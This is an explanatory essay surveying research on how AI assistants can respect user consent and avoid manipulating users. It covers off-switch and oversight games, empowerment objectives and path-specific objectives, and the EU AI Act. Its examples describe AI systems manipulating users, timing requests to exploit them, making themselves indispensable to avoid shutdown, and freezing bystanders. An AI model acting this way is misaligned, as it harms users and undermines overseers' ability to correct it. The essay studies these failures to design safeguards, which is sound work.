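Demski's robot mainly applies the subjective test, because it looks for what Ruth wants and understands. Singh's objective test would accept a glance that she and the robot both recognise as a signal, but probably not a pattern in her behaviour that only the robot has noticed. The practical test concerns the robot and its maker, so it adds information that no study of Ruth's mind could supply. If she depends on the robot so heavily that she dare not refuse it, her consent could fail this test even if it is sincere and well informed.

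### Side effects

Nobody can understand all the consequences of an action. If the robot walks to the shop for bananas, it slightly disturbs the weather, and this may change which cities hurricanes destroy years later. Demski thinks Ruth can still give informed consent to the trip, because hurricanes will destroy cities whatever the robot does, and the trip does not foreseeably make the overall pattern worse. But if the robot walked in just the right way to cause a series of hurricanes that wrecked the economy, she would have to consent to that separately.

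He compares this to research on *impact measures*, which try to quantify how much an AI system's action changes the world. A consent rule needs to quantify how far a change departs from what the person expects. He offers a definition that he calls very rough, in which Ruth consents to X if she wants X and understands the consequences of the robot doing X. Here X is something like a probability distribution over the plans the robot might carry out. On this definition, she approves the ordinary ways of buying bananas all at once, but a bizarre plan needs its own permission.

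Expectations are an unreliable standard, though, because the manufacturer and the robot can both change them. Demski is unsure whether the robot may gently encourage Ruth to open up about her private life, and suggests that the booklet could warn her about it. The warning would make this encouragement an expected consequence, and so part of what she consents to. A manufacturer could cover almost anything in this way, much as Facebook's defenders relied on its terms of use. The robot's habits will also shape her expectations. If every conversation about chores drifts towards her friendships for a year, she will come to expect that, and her permission to discuss chores will seem to include it.

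### Could the robot just learn what people value?

One critic objected that autonomy is itself something people value. A system that learned human values correctly would respect the autonomy of everyone who wanted it to, and there seems to be no reason to impose autonomy on people who don't care about it.

Demski replied by comparing respect for autonomy to *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A perfect value learner would also accept correction whenever people really wanted it to. Designers want corrigibility anyway, in case the value learning goes wrong, and he thinks respect for autonomy is useful for the same reason. He added that a value learner might be able to satisfy people best by changing what they want. Changing people's wants usually involves fooling them, so a consent rule would forbid it even if they ended up satisfied.

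The critic noted that people want autonomy partly for its own sake, but want corrigibility only for what it helps them get. This difference does not count against having a safeguard, and the critic seemed to accept that part of the argument.

The harder objection is that consent may be no easier to learn than values. The robot can't tell whether Ruth is informed without knowing what she believes, or whether she consents without knowing what she wants. People are often confused about both. Demski concedes that his approach probably faces all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, and perhaps more. He claims only that it uses the same knowledge in a less dangerous way.

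Another reader was more hopeful, since informed consent is less complex than the whole of human values and a system might learn it reasonably well. But the same reader thought that a robot with a slightly mistaken idea of consent would have no reason to improve it, whereas a somewhat corrigible system should try to become more corrigible because people would prefer that.

The proposal also needs an exception for people who cannot consent. Demski worries that the robot might be unable to change a baby's nappy, and suggests that other principles may apply when someone lacks the capacity for informed consent. But some consequences may be too complicated for any adult to understand. If the robot could use its own judgement about those, the exception would cover more as the robot became more capable, and would apply most where Ruth was least able to check that judgement.

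### Explaining changes minds

Suppose Ruth tells the robot to clear out her attic, and it knows that the boxes there contain letters from her friends. It could tell her that she is about to lose 300 letters from people she used to write to, or that she has 11 boxes of old paper next to the boiler flue. Both are true, and she would want to know both. The robot may be able to predict that she will keep the letters if she hears about her friends first, and throw them out if she hears about the fire risk first.

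Demski's treatment of the golem rules out choosing the order that gets a particular answer, but leaves open which order the robot should use instead. This is Kumar's problem of the babysitter, who has to leave the crayons somewhere. The robot could warn Ruth that the order may sway her, but the warning would influence her too.

A designer could tell the robot to pick whichever explanation leaves Ruth with the best understanding, and to ignore what she is likely to decide. This instruction seems right, but it would be hard for the robot to follow completely, because it has to model her wishes closely to infer consent, and the same model predicts how she will respond to each explanation. By agreeing to be watched, she may also fall into the autonomy trap that Pistilli and Trevelin describe.

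### A chatbot that can change the answer

Demski states his proposal informally. The closest mathematical treatment, Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), deals with a simpler power, that of switching a system off. Carey and Everitt ask what must be true of an AI system and its user for that power to protect the user.

The paper's example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The user is equally likely to value the conversation or to be better off without it. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks it to continue when she values the conversation and to shut down when she would be better off without it. If it manipulates her, she asks for the opposite. Her utility is +1 if the chatbot continues and she values the conversation, −1 if it continues and she would be better off without it, and 0 if it shuts down. The table gives the results of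 four strategies.

| What the chatbot does | She values the conversation | She does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, and obeys | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Does not manipulate, and always continues | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates, and obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, and does the opposite of what she asks | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |

In the third row, the chatbot obeys every instruction and the user is still worse off than if it had shut down at once. A rule that only required it to follow her instructions would allow this.

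The fourth strategy does as well as the first because the two reversals cancel out. Carey and Everitt object that if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give her −1, while shutting it down would give her 0. The chatbot brings about what she wants, but she does not control it, so the example illustrates the distinction between consent and a good outcome.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

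Carey and Everitt define three conditions. In their notation, *H* = 0 means the user asks for shutdown, *S* = 0 means the system shuts down, *U* is the user's utility, and *U*(*S*=0) is what it would be if the system shut down. Let *k* stand for everything she knows when she decides.

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if she asks, or P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we imagine someone setting her request to shutdown, so the system cannot meet the condition just by making sure she never asks.
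- **Vigilance:** she asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse for her, given what she knows. If E[*U* | *k*] < E[*U*(*S*=0) | *k*], then *H* = 0. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave her below a neutral level on average, or E[*U*(*S*=0)] ≥ 0.

The caution condition is included because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If Ruth's friends now hear from her only through her assistant, she may be better off keeping it on, even if she regrets installing it. She would be vigilant and the assistant would be obedient, but she would still have lost something. Caution rules this out if the neutral level is how well off she was before she had the assistant.

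If all three conditions hold, the user's expected utility cannot be negative. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide the situations she might find herself in into two groups. In group A, given what she knows, continuing is worse for her than shutdown. Group B contains all the others.
2. In group A, she asks for shutdown because she is vigilant, and the system shuts down because it is obedient. Her expected utility is therefore exactly what shutdown gives her.
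3. In group B, what the system actually does is at least as good for her as shutdown, because otherwise the situation would belong to group A.
4. Averaging over both groups gives E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*(*S*=0)], and caution means that the right-hand side is at least 0.

The guarantee is about averages, so an unlucky user can still lose. It also requires a lot of her. The expected utilities in the definition of vigilance depend on what the system will actually do, so if it hides something harmful, she has to ask for shutdown whenever a perfect reasoner with her information would, even if everything looks fine to her. The system is responsible for ensuring that she does, so whether it meets the definition depends on who is using it, and may also depend on how tired she is at the time.

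### Manipulation that the definition allows

Carey and Everitt admit that a system could meet all three conditions and still manipulate its user. The conditions would prevent it from using threats, deception or silence to avoid a shutdown she needed, but it could still influence her mood, her preferences, or her instructions about other things if it also did enough good. In their example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure benefits the user by 100 points and the manipulation harms her by 20, she is 80 points better off letting the system continue, so a vigilant user has no reason to stop it. A consent constraint would be stricter, because it would require permission however large the benefit.

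The definition also takes the person's utility as given, which is a problem if the system can change what she values. Bob's system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If he leaves it on, he is vigilant by his new scores, although by his original scores he should have switched it off. The caution condition helps somewhat, because a system that leaves Bob miserable without his videos is not cautious by his new scores. But if it had made him love the videos without making him miss them, it could meet all three conditions by those scores.

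Developers would also struggle to build such a system. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that can pursue any goal subject to the three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, are defined by the user's true utility. A developer who knew that utility could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for the user's instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user or training the system to explain its plans in detail. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one. Explaining plans is also where the system could influence the user in Demski's proposal.

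Another approach is to make the system indifferent to her answer by giving it a compensating reward whenever she shuts it down. It then gains nothing by persuading her to leave it on, but Carey and Everitt show that she may still be at risk. In one of their examples, an indifferent system manipulates the user because this serves its ordinary goal. As a side effect, she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she needs it, and her average utility is −1/4. So even if Ruth's assistant scored the same whether she agreed or refused, it could distort her answer while pursuing something else.

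Another example supports Demski's argument for a safeguard. A user wants one of three options. A system that maximises her values, as it understands them, can manipulate her before she says which one. If it correctly predicts how the manipulation will distort her answer, it can correct for this and give her an average of more than 2/3. If its prediction is wrong, she gets −2/3. A system that leaves her alone and does what she asks gives her 2/3 in both cases.

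### Consent compared with an off switch

The same proof works for a consent rule. Suppose the robot acts only if Ruth agrees, she refuses every action she should expect to be worse than doing nothing, and doing nothing never leaves her below the neutral level. Then she cannot lose on average. Here too the protection depends on her answer, so a system that can change her answer can remove the protection.

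The rules differ most when Ruth gives no answer. A system with an off switch keeps acting while she is asleep or distracted, so she has to supervise it constantly, which Carey and Everitt count as a drawback. A robot that needs consent stops when she is silent. Stopping is safer if doing nothing is harmless, but it would be a poor rule for a system that runs an electricity network.

Vigilance also differs from valid consent, and a system could satisfy a rule requiring one while breaking a rule requiring the other. A vigilant user gives the right instruction, however she came to give it, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system might even manipulate her into being vigilant. Whether her consent is valid depends on how she came to give it, and she can validly consent to something that turns out badly or that she had good reason to refuse.

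An off switch is much easier to use than a consent requirement, because one command stops everything. Consent lets Ruth send the robot for bananas while forbidding it to touch her letters, but she has to answer more questions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that asking for explicit consent to every decision would probably fail, as it did with cookie banners, because people stop paying attention.

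In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how a system could learn when to ask. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or check. She can intervene only if the AI asks and she has chosen to check. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and the person learned to check there, with no safety violations. The person's corrections were random moves chosen only to avoid the lava. Training two language models in these roles also reduced violations in more realistic tasks, such as ones where an AI might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock.

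Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the AI cannot benefit from acting more independently if doing so harms the person. For those conditions to hold, the designer must set the costs and penalties so that the AI's interests line up with the person's. The person cannot stop an AI that chooses not to ask. The model also treats asking as a single move with no wording, so it cannot show whether the AI would learn to ask persuasively.

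### When the machine knows more

In the original *off-switch game* (2017), a machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for her decision. If she is rational and has all the information the machine has, it never does better by acting without waiting for her decision.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, an AI has written code to delete a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code suits the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what running it is worth to both of them.

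| | Code for the older version | Code for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the AI runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is newer, and the average rises to 7/4. But on version 2.0 the AI will sometimes run code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was. A consent constraint would forbid this and lower the average by 3/4 of a point.

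The AI can fix this by telling her which code it has written. She can then run it only when it suits her computer, which raises the average to 2, and the AI loses nothing by always waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed. But partial measures can backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more precise information about her own computer makes it best for the AI to ask her less often.

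Ruth could easily take in one fact about some code, but a robot that has watched her for a year could not tell her everything it has observed, so it has to choose what to mention. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to control what such a machine does and says by ranking its goals. Waiting for the person comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Nayebi weights the goals so that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

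Nayebi proves that a machine with these goals always waits in a one-round game, whether it or the person knows more. But the machine counts as truthful if each of its sentences is true, and both angioplasty videos would pass that test. To show that the person benefits, Nayebi also has to assume that she is vigilant, and the machine could make her less vigilant by choosing which true sentences she hears.

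### Other people and other machines

Demski designed his robot for a single owner, and he thinks getting consent from all of humanity is probably impossible. He suggests the robot might need consent only from the people an action affects, but an action that affected the whole future would then seem to need everyone's consent. In Singh's more ordinary example, a software agent needs permission from both its user, Alice, and her friends before it posts a photograph of them together.

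Consent also becomes harder to track when one software agent passes work to another. If Ruth withdraws her permission halfway through a task, a second agent may carry on because nobody has told it, and other companies may already have stored her data. Shutting a system down raises the same problem, so Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if any agents it has created have shut down too.

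Ruth may even take on obligations without knowing it. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal consent model for software agents, notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract made by such an agent can bind the person it acts for even if she is unaware of the contract. If Ruth's robot orders the bananas online, it may accept the shop's terms on her behalf. By Demski's standard, the robot should first tell her about any term she would not expect, and it would again have to decide how to describe it.

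## Assistants built to protect the user's ability to choose

Demski's robot and Carey and Everitt's off switch protect Ruth only if she gives the right answer. Other researchers have tried to protect her power to decide without relying on any particular answer. They look at how much of what happens still depends on her, or at what the system gains by changing her, and their assistants might never ask her whether she agrees.

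A case from Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, shows why someone might want an assistant that protects the user's ability to choose. A patient declines a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that tries to satisfy her preferences over her whole life may decide that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright, a philosopher who draws on Kant, would have the AI respect her refusal first and then help with her fear. Both AIs might start by reassuring her, but if she stayed afraid, only the one trying to satisfy her lifetime preferences would have a reason to force or manipulate her.

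### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Let *A* be her action and *S* the state of the world some time later. The information that her action carries about that state is

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

where H is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H(*S*) is how unsure an observer would be about the outcome without knowing what she did, and H(*S* | *A*) is how unsure the observer would still be after finding out. Her empowerment is the highest value of I(*A*; *S*) she could reach by varying how she chooses.

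Suppose Ruth writes to one of four friends each Sunday, and chooses each equally often. If the letter always goes to the friend she picks, her choice removes all the uncertainty about who will hear from her, and she has 2 bits of empowerment. If her assistant ignores her and always writes to Marta, she has none. Suppose instead that the assistant follows her choice half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Her chosen friend gets the letter with probability 5/8, and each of the others with probability 1/8. That leaves about 1.55 bits of uncertainty, so she has only about 0.45 bits of empowerment. By this measure, overriding her half the time removes more than three-quarters of her influence.

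Many researchers now use *effective empowerment*, which is the information a person's actions carry given how she actually behaves. If Ruth writes only to Marta out of habit, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because she could write to any of the four. Her effective empowerment is zero, because her action never varies. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore increase it by persuading her to divide her letters evenly, whether or not she likes the other three.

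Neither measure accounts for why she chooses as she does. If a year of influence had replaced her four friends with four gambling websites, and she visited each equally often, she would still have 2 bits.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Researchers first used empowerment in this area because an assistant that guesses a person's goal may guess wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, placed a simulated person in a grid, boxed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When an assistant that inferred her goal had two candidates and one was right, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, she reached it only 55% of the time. In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto her goal, and she stood next to it, giving no further clue, until time ran out. With an assistant that had no list of goals and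 instead maximised her empowerment, she always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a difficult game in which they steer a spacecraft to a landing site, sharing the controls with a software copilot. One version of the copilot received a bonus based on a rough substitute for empowerment: how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and kept the craft hovering, since from there it could still go almost anywhere.

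People often make choices that limit their later options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) do not want an assistant to stand in the way of such choices. Their example, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. A consent constraint handles this case easily because it lets people agree to things that close off other options.

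Myers and colleagues found a way to estimate effective empowerment in more complicated settings, including a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points with this method, 69 when the assistant moved at random, and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward function. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a different pot was nearly full.

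They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees that the person does reasonably well by her own goals on average. The proof assumes that her goals are spread evenly over every state she could be in, which isn't true of real people, such as the family with the child.

### Finishing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often start well but then write too much, making decisions that the programmer wanted to make. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that easily predicted text carries little information about what the programmer wants, so she loses little if the assistant writes it. By this reasoning, the assistant should stop where her next choice matters.

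The researchers trained the assistant on existing programs, each cut at a random point. A second copy of the model estimated how likely the text after the cut was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The threshold was about 80% in their simulations and about 6% in their study with people. This training uses no user ratings, so it avoids the incentive to please users that Williams and colleagues found.

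Eighteen programmers tried the assistant alongside an untrained version that wrote at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was small and used programming puzzles, but it suggests that people value an assistant that stops early enough to leave choices to them.

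The method is harder to trust with Ruth's letters, because predictable text can still be important. When a friend invites her to stay, "I'd love to come" may be by far the most likely reply, but Ruth should be the one to decide whether to go. The assistant could also make her more predictable. If a year of its suggestions had given her a set way of answering her friends, more of each reply would pass the threshold, and the assistant would write more of it.

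### Bystanders

An assistant that empowers Ruth may do so at the expense of her sister, who never agreed to anything. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids of 25 squares. The user and the bystander walked to goals that kept reappearing elsewhere, and boxes could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows how often the bystander's actions had less effect than they did with an assistant that moved at random.

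| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user, perhaps because her movements interfered with its plan. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze her, since its calculations already assumed that she would wander.

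In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let her out. If the baseline were instead an assistant that did nothing, she would have lost nothing, so what counts as harm again depends on the baseline.

Another version of the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this version increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much convenience Ruth should give up for her sister's freedom, and Ruth's consent cannot settle that.

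### Giving no credit for changing the user

The designs so far reward an assistant for keeping a person's choices effective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead describes a way to remove the reward for changing her. In its diagram of causes and effects, an action can raise the system's score directly or by first changing the "delicate state", which might be the user's opinions or mood. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect, by scoring each action as if the delicate state were whatever it would have been under some default action.

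Suppose Ruth's assistant gets a point for every minute she spends reading its news summary. A plain summary leaves her calm, and she reads for 10 minutes. An alarming summary makes her anxious, and she reads for 20, though she would read it for only 8 if she stayed calm. Ordinary training favours the alarming summary because it scores 20 points rather than 10. A path-specific objective, with the plain summary as the default, scores the alarming one as if Ruth had stayed calm, so it favours the plain summary by 10 points to 8.

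The designer needs a model of Ruth good enough to simulate what she would have done if she had stayed calm. Like Carey and Everitt's indifferent system, the assistant can also cause harm as a side effect. If a calm Ruth would read the alarming summary for 11 minutes, the assistant would choose that summary and make her anxious.

### Penalising every change in values

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training a model solely to empower a designated person, the *principal*, to guide and correct it. In one example, the principal tells the model to throw away all the food in the pantry. The model fails if it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, because it is then serving some other aim. In another example, the model passes by closing a refrigerator door that someone left open and telling the principal, since the door is easy to reopen but spoiled food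 is hard to restore.

A model also fails this standard if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms would therefore add technical limits on what principals can order, so correction would no longer be the only goal. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

An assistant of this kind must not manipulate its principal into giving convenient corrections. In his 2024 post *Formal Faux Corrigibility*, Max Harms admitted that he did not know how to formally distinguish manipulation from good counsel. As a stopgap, he suggested penalising both, by penalising any difference between the principal's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms regretted that this would discourage the system even from discussing the history of philosophy.

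The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thought the stopgap was worse than Harms realised, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only what the person values for its own sake. The system could tell someone that a shop is closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it should not tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs.

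Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, but said he had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The distinction is also hard to apply to Ruth. She may write letters partly to keep her friends and partly because she enjoys it. If the assistant tells her that Marta prefers the telephone, it changes her plan, and after a year of phone calls she may no longer care about letters.

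### Governing the path of preferences

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, starts from the premise that people form preferences by interacting with tools, institutions and each other, so an AI they use every day will affect those preferences whatever its designers intend. The paper therefore rejects the aim of leaving people's values untouched. Kanwal and Tran would let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints on how it changes that person.

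| Constraint | What it limits | What designers still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values | How to represent and compare these layers |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end | When to ask, and what she could have changed |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences depart from a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
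| Epistemic integrity | Growth in the factual errors behind her preferences | How to measure error, and by whose evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what she wants | The formula |

Each constraint covers some of the others' weaknesses. Bob, whose system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, would pass the test of reflective endorsement because he ends up delighted. But the third and fourth constraints could rule out the videos, since they shifted his preferences a long way and presumably gave him many false beliefs.

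The third has the most detailed mathematics. Let *θₜ* be the person's preferences at time *t*. The system predicts the average of *θₜ* under its own plan and under the baseline. The distance between the two averages must stay below one limit at every step, and its total over time must stay below another. However, comparing averages can miss influence. Suppose a news feed is equally likely to push Ruth to the far left or to the far right, and on the baseline she would have stayed in the centre. Her average position is the centre in both cases, so the measured distance is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would fix this.

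Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest it could be a human tutor in education and minimal intervention elsewhere, but they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing path includes addiction or violence. The limits also have no numerical values yet. If the developer of Ruth's assistant chose them, it could permit as much influence as it wanted and still meet every constraint.

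### Counsel and manipulation

None of these designs contains a definition of manipulation, and Byrnes suspects that none robust enough for AI safety exists. He considers a very capable system with two goals: to bring about some outcome, such as everybody feeling as much pleasure as possible, and to respect people's norms. It could meet both goals by gradually shifting the norms until people welcomed the outcome. Byrnes looked for a precise rule against manipulation because such a rule might prevent this.

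Byrnes's explanation of why he did not find one begins with ordinary speech. If a stranger lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people say the stranger was responsible. They trace the act back to the stranger's will and stop there, even though every desire has causes, including hormones, upbringing and earlier conversations. The better a system predicts Ruth, the less it needs the idea of a decision that comes from her alone. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes cites the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and he expects that an AI could describe its own conduct just as generously.

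One of the candidates Byrnes considers is Demski's suggestion that an agent is recognisable because its results are easier to predict than its steps. For example, an observer can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without being able to foresee the moves. Byrnes objects that if an AI brainwashed someone into wanting as many paperclips as possible, she would still be an agent by this test, provided she pursued them ingeniously enough.

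Empowerment fails in the same way, as Ruth's gambling websites show. Jacob Cannell, who has argued for building AI around human empowerment, agreed in the discussion under the essay that an empowered person may still be manipulated. Manipulating people might even be the best way for an AI to maximise their empowerment. Cannell thinks every approach will face this problem.

Byrnes has more sympathy for making the system indifferent to what people end up wanting, which is roughly what a path-specific objective does. He rejects it because he most wants AI to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another way, so it can't be indifferent to what she ends up believing, and her beliefs affect what she wants.

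Suppose Ruth misunderstands her pension. If the designers put her beliefs in the delicate state, the assistant gets no reward for correcting her. If they put only her desires in it, the assistant gets no reward for making her want a different pension, but it may still change what she wants by choosing which mistakes to correct.

### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter answered the point about advisers by saying they should aim for full understanding rather than any particular conclusion. A designer might give Demski's robot much the same instruction. Ruth's assistant would then do equally well whether or not she moved her pension, as long as she could explain the case for moving it.

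Another proposal was that AI systems should influence people's beliefs mainly on questions those people have asked, without planning for what the beliefs will lead to. A system with a further concern would state it openly instead of working it into the framing of its answer.

In a third reply, a commenter argued that people knowingly agree to let therapists and life coaches change them, and that this consent turns what would be manipulation into guidance. Someone else pointed out that many people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated. They had expected the coach to be good for them, but had not approved in advance everything the coach might do. Consent therefore helps with the clear cases, but a coach and client may still disagree about how much the client agreed to.

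Ruth could also tell the system not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. One participant imagined an AI that likes pink ponies and admits, when asked, that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful. The user can then tell it to stop. A sceptic replied that an AI that really wanted ponies could keep anyone from asking, or act so that an honest answer sounded harmless.

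John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave an indirect reason to think that a definition exists. He argued that a general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. It would accomplish very little if the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, so its parts must have some way to cooperate without manipulating each other. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He thought that a person drying a sweater for a party keeps the party at the back of her mind throughout. Wentworth replied that people often forget the larger goal. Even if he is right, his argument does not provide the definition.

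Demski proposed sorting changes of mind by whether the person trusts the process behind them. Most people would defer to their opinions a year from now, because they expect to learn from experience, but not to the opinions they would have on heroin, even though the drug would make them want more of it. He suggested training a fast AI to predict where a slow, trustworthy process of reflection would lead. The AI would then lose useful information if it corrupted that process. He admitted that what makes a process trustworthy is still a big question, probably as complicated as human values.

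Byrnes's objections to the individual proposals are more convincing than his account of why they fail. You can describe much manipulation without mentioning free will. In one commenter's description, a speaker gives someone false or partial information, she acts on the resulting mistaken belief, and her action serves the speaker's aims instead of her own. This description doesn't cover an assistant that says only true things in the most effective order.

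Byrnes also sets a very high standard, because he wants a definition that would hold against a system much more capable than the people it advises. Another participant thought that human judgement could identify manipulation well enough to give people a future they would like, if not a perfect one. That seems plausible for Ruth's present assistant. Its developer can forbid it to use records of when she says yes to decide when to ask her, without first defining manipulation.

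### A definition for auditors

Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger attempted a more practical definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They found that definitions of manipulation tend to depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Their own definition uses the first three, and counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly.

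The words "as if" avoid the question of whether software can intend anything. If Ruth's assistant scores points when she agrees, and moves its eleven o'clock request when her habits change, it acts as if it intended to influence her. She doesn't know why it asks at eleven, so the influence is covert. Kumar's babysitter, who has no such aim, would not count as manipulative. The young doctor who charmed the cancer patient into chemotherapy probably would count, even if the treatment saved the patient's life, because the definition does not require harm.

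Covertness is the most useful part of the definition against Byrnes's argument. It allows an adviser to care a great deal what Ruth comes to believe, as long as the adviser is open about this and about how it is trying to persuade her. This does not require her decisions to be uncaused.

But an assistant can be open about its aim without disclosing its method. It might tell Ruth that its aim is for her to move her pension, and then choose among 50 honest explanations by predicting her answer to each. To disclose the method too, it would have to tell her which explanations it rejected and how it expected her to answer them. Few people would read all of that, and the assistant could predict which people would.

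## The EU ban on manipulative AI and developers' own rules

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI without defining manipulation. Article 5 of its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, prohibits certain forms of manipulation in point (a) and certain forms of exploiting vulnerable people in point (b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Regulators can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

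Both bans depend on how a system influenced someone's behaviour and how much harm followed, not on whether the person consented. A system can therefore legally manipulate people who never agreed to it if it does them no serious harm.

### The four conditions

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
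3. The technique is meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". She therefore takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

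Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin, and her assistant has learned that she agrees to most things late at night. At eleven one evening it recommends a savings account run by its developer. It mentions the high interest rate first and the exit fee last, and everything it says is true. She moves €60,000 and later finds that withdrawing it costs €9,000.

The assistant's timing probably counts as a manipulative technique, which the Commission defines as one that undermines people's free choice, typically by exploiting their biases or circumstances that make them easier to influence. One of its examples is a hidden system that reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A technique can count even if the developer didn't intend it. The guidelines explicitly cover systems that learn manipulative techniques because their training rewards them, as happened with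 the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval.

The developer might reply that the manipulation was incidental. The Commission accepts this defence only if the developer took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. This defence would be hard to make if the same late-night pattern appeared in the assistant's logs for thousands of users.

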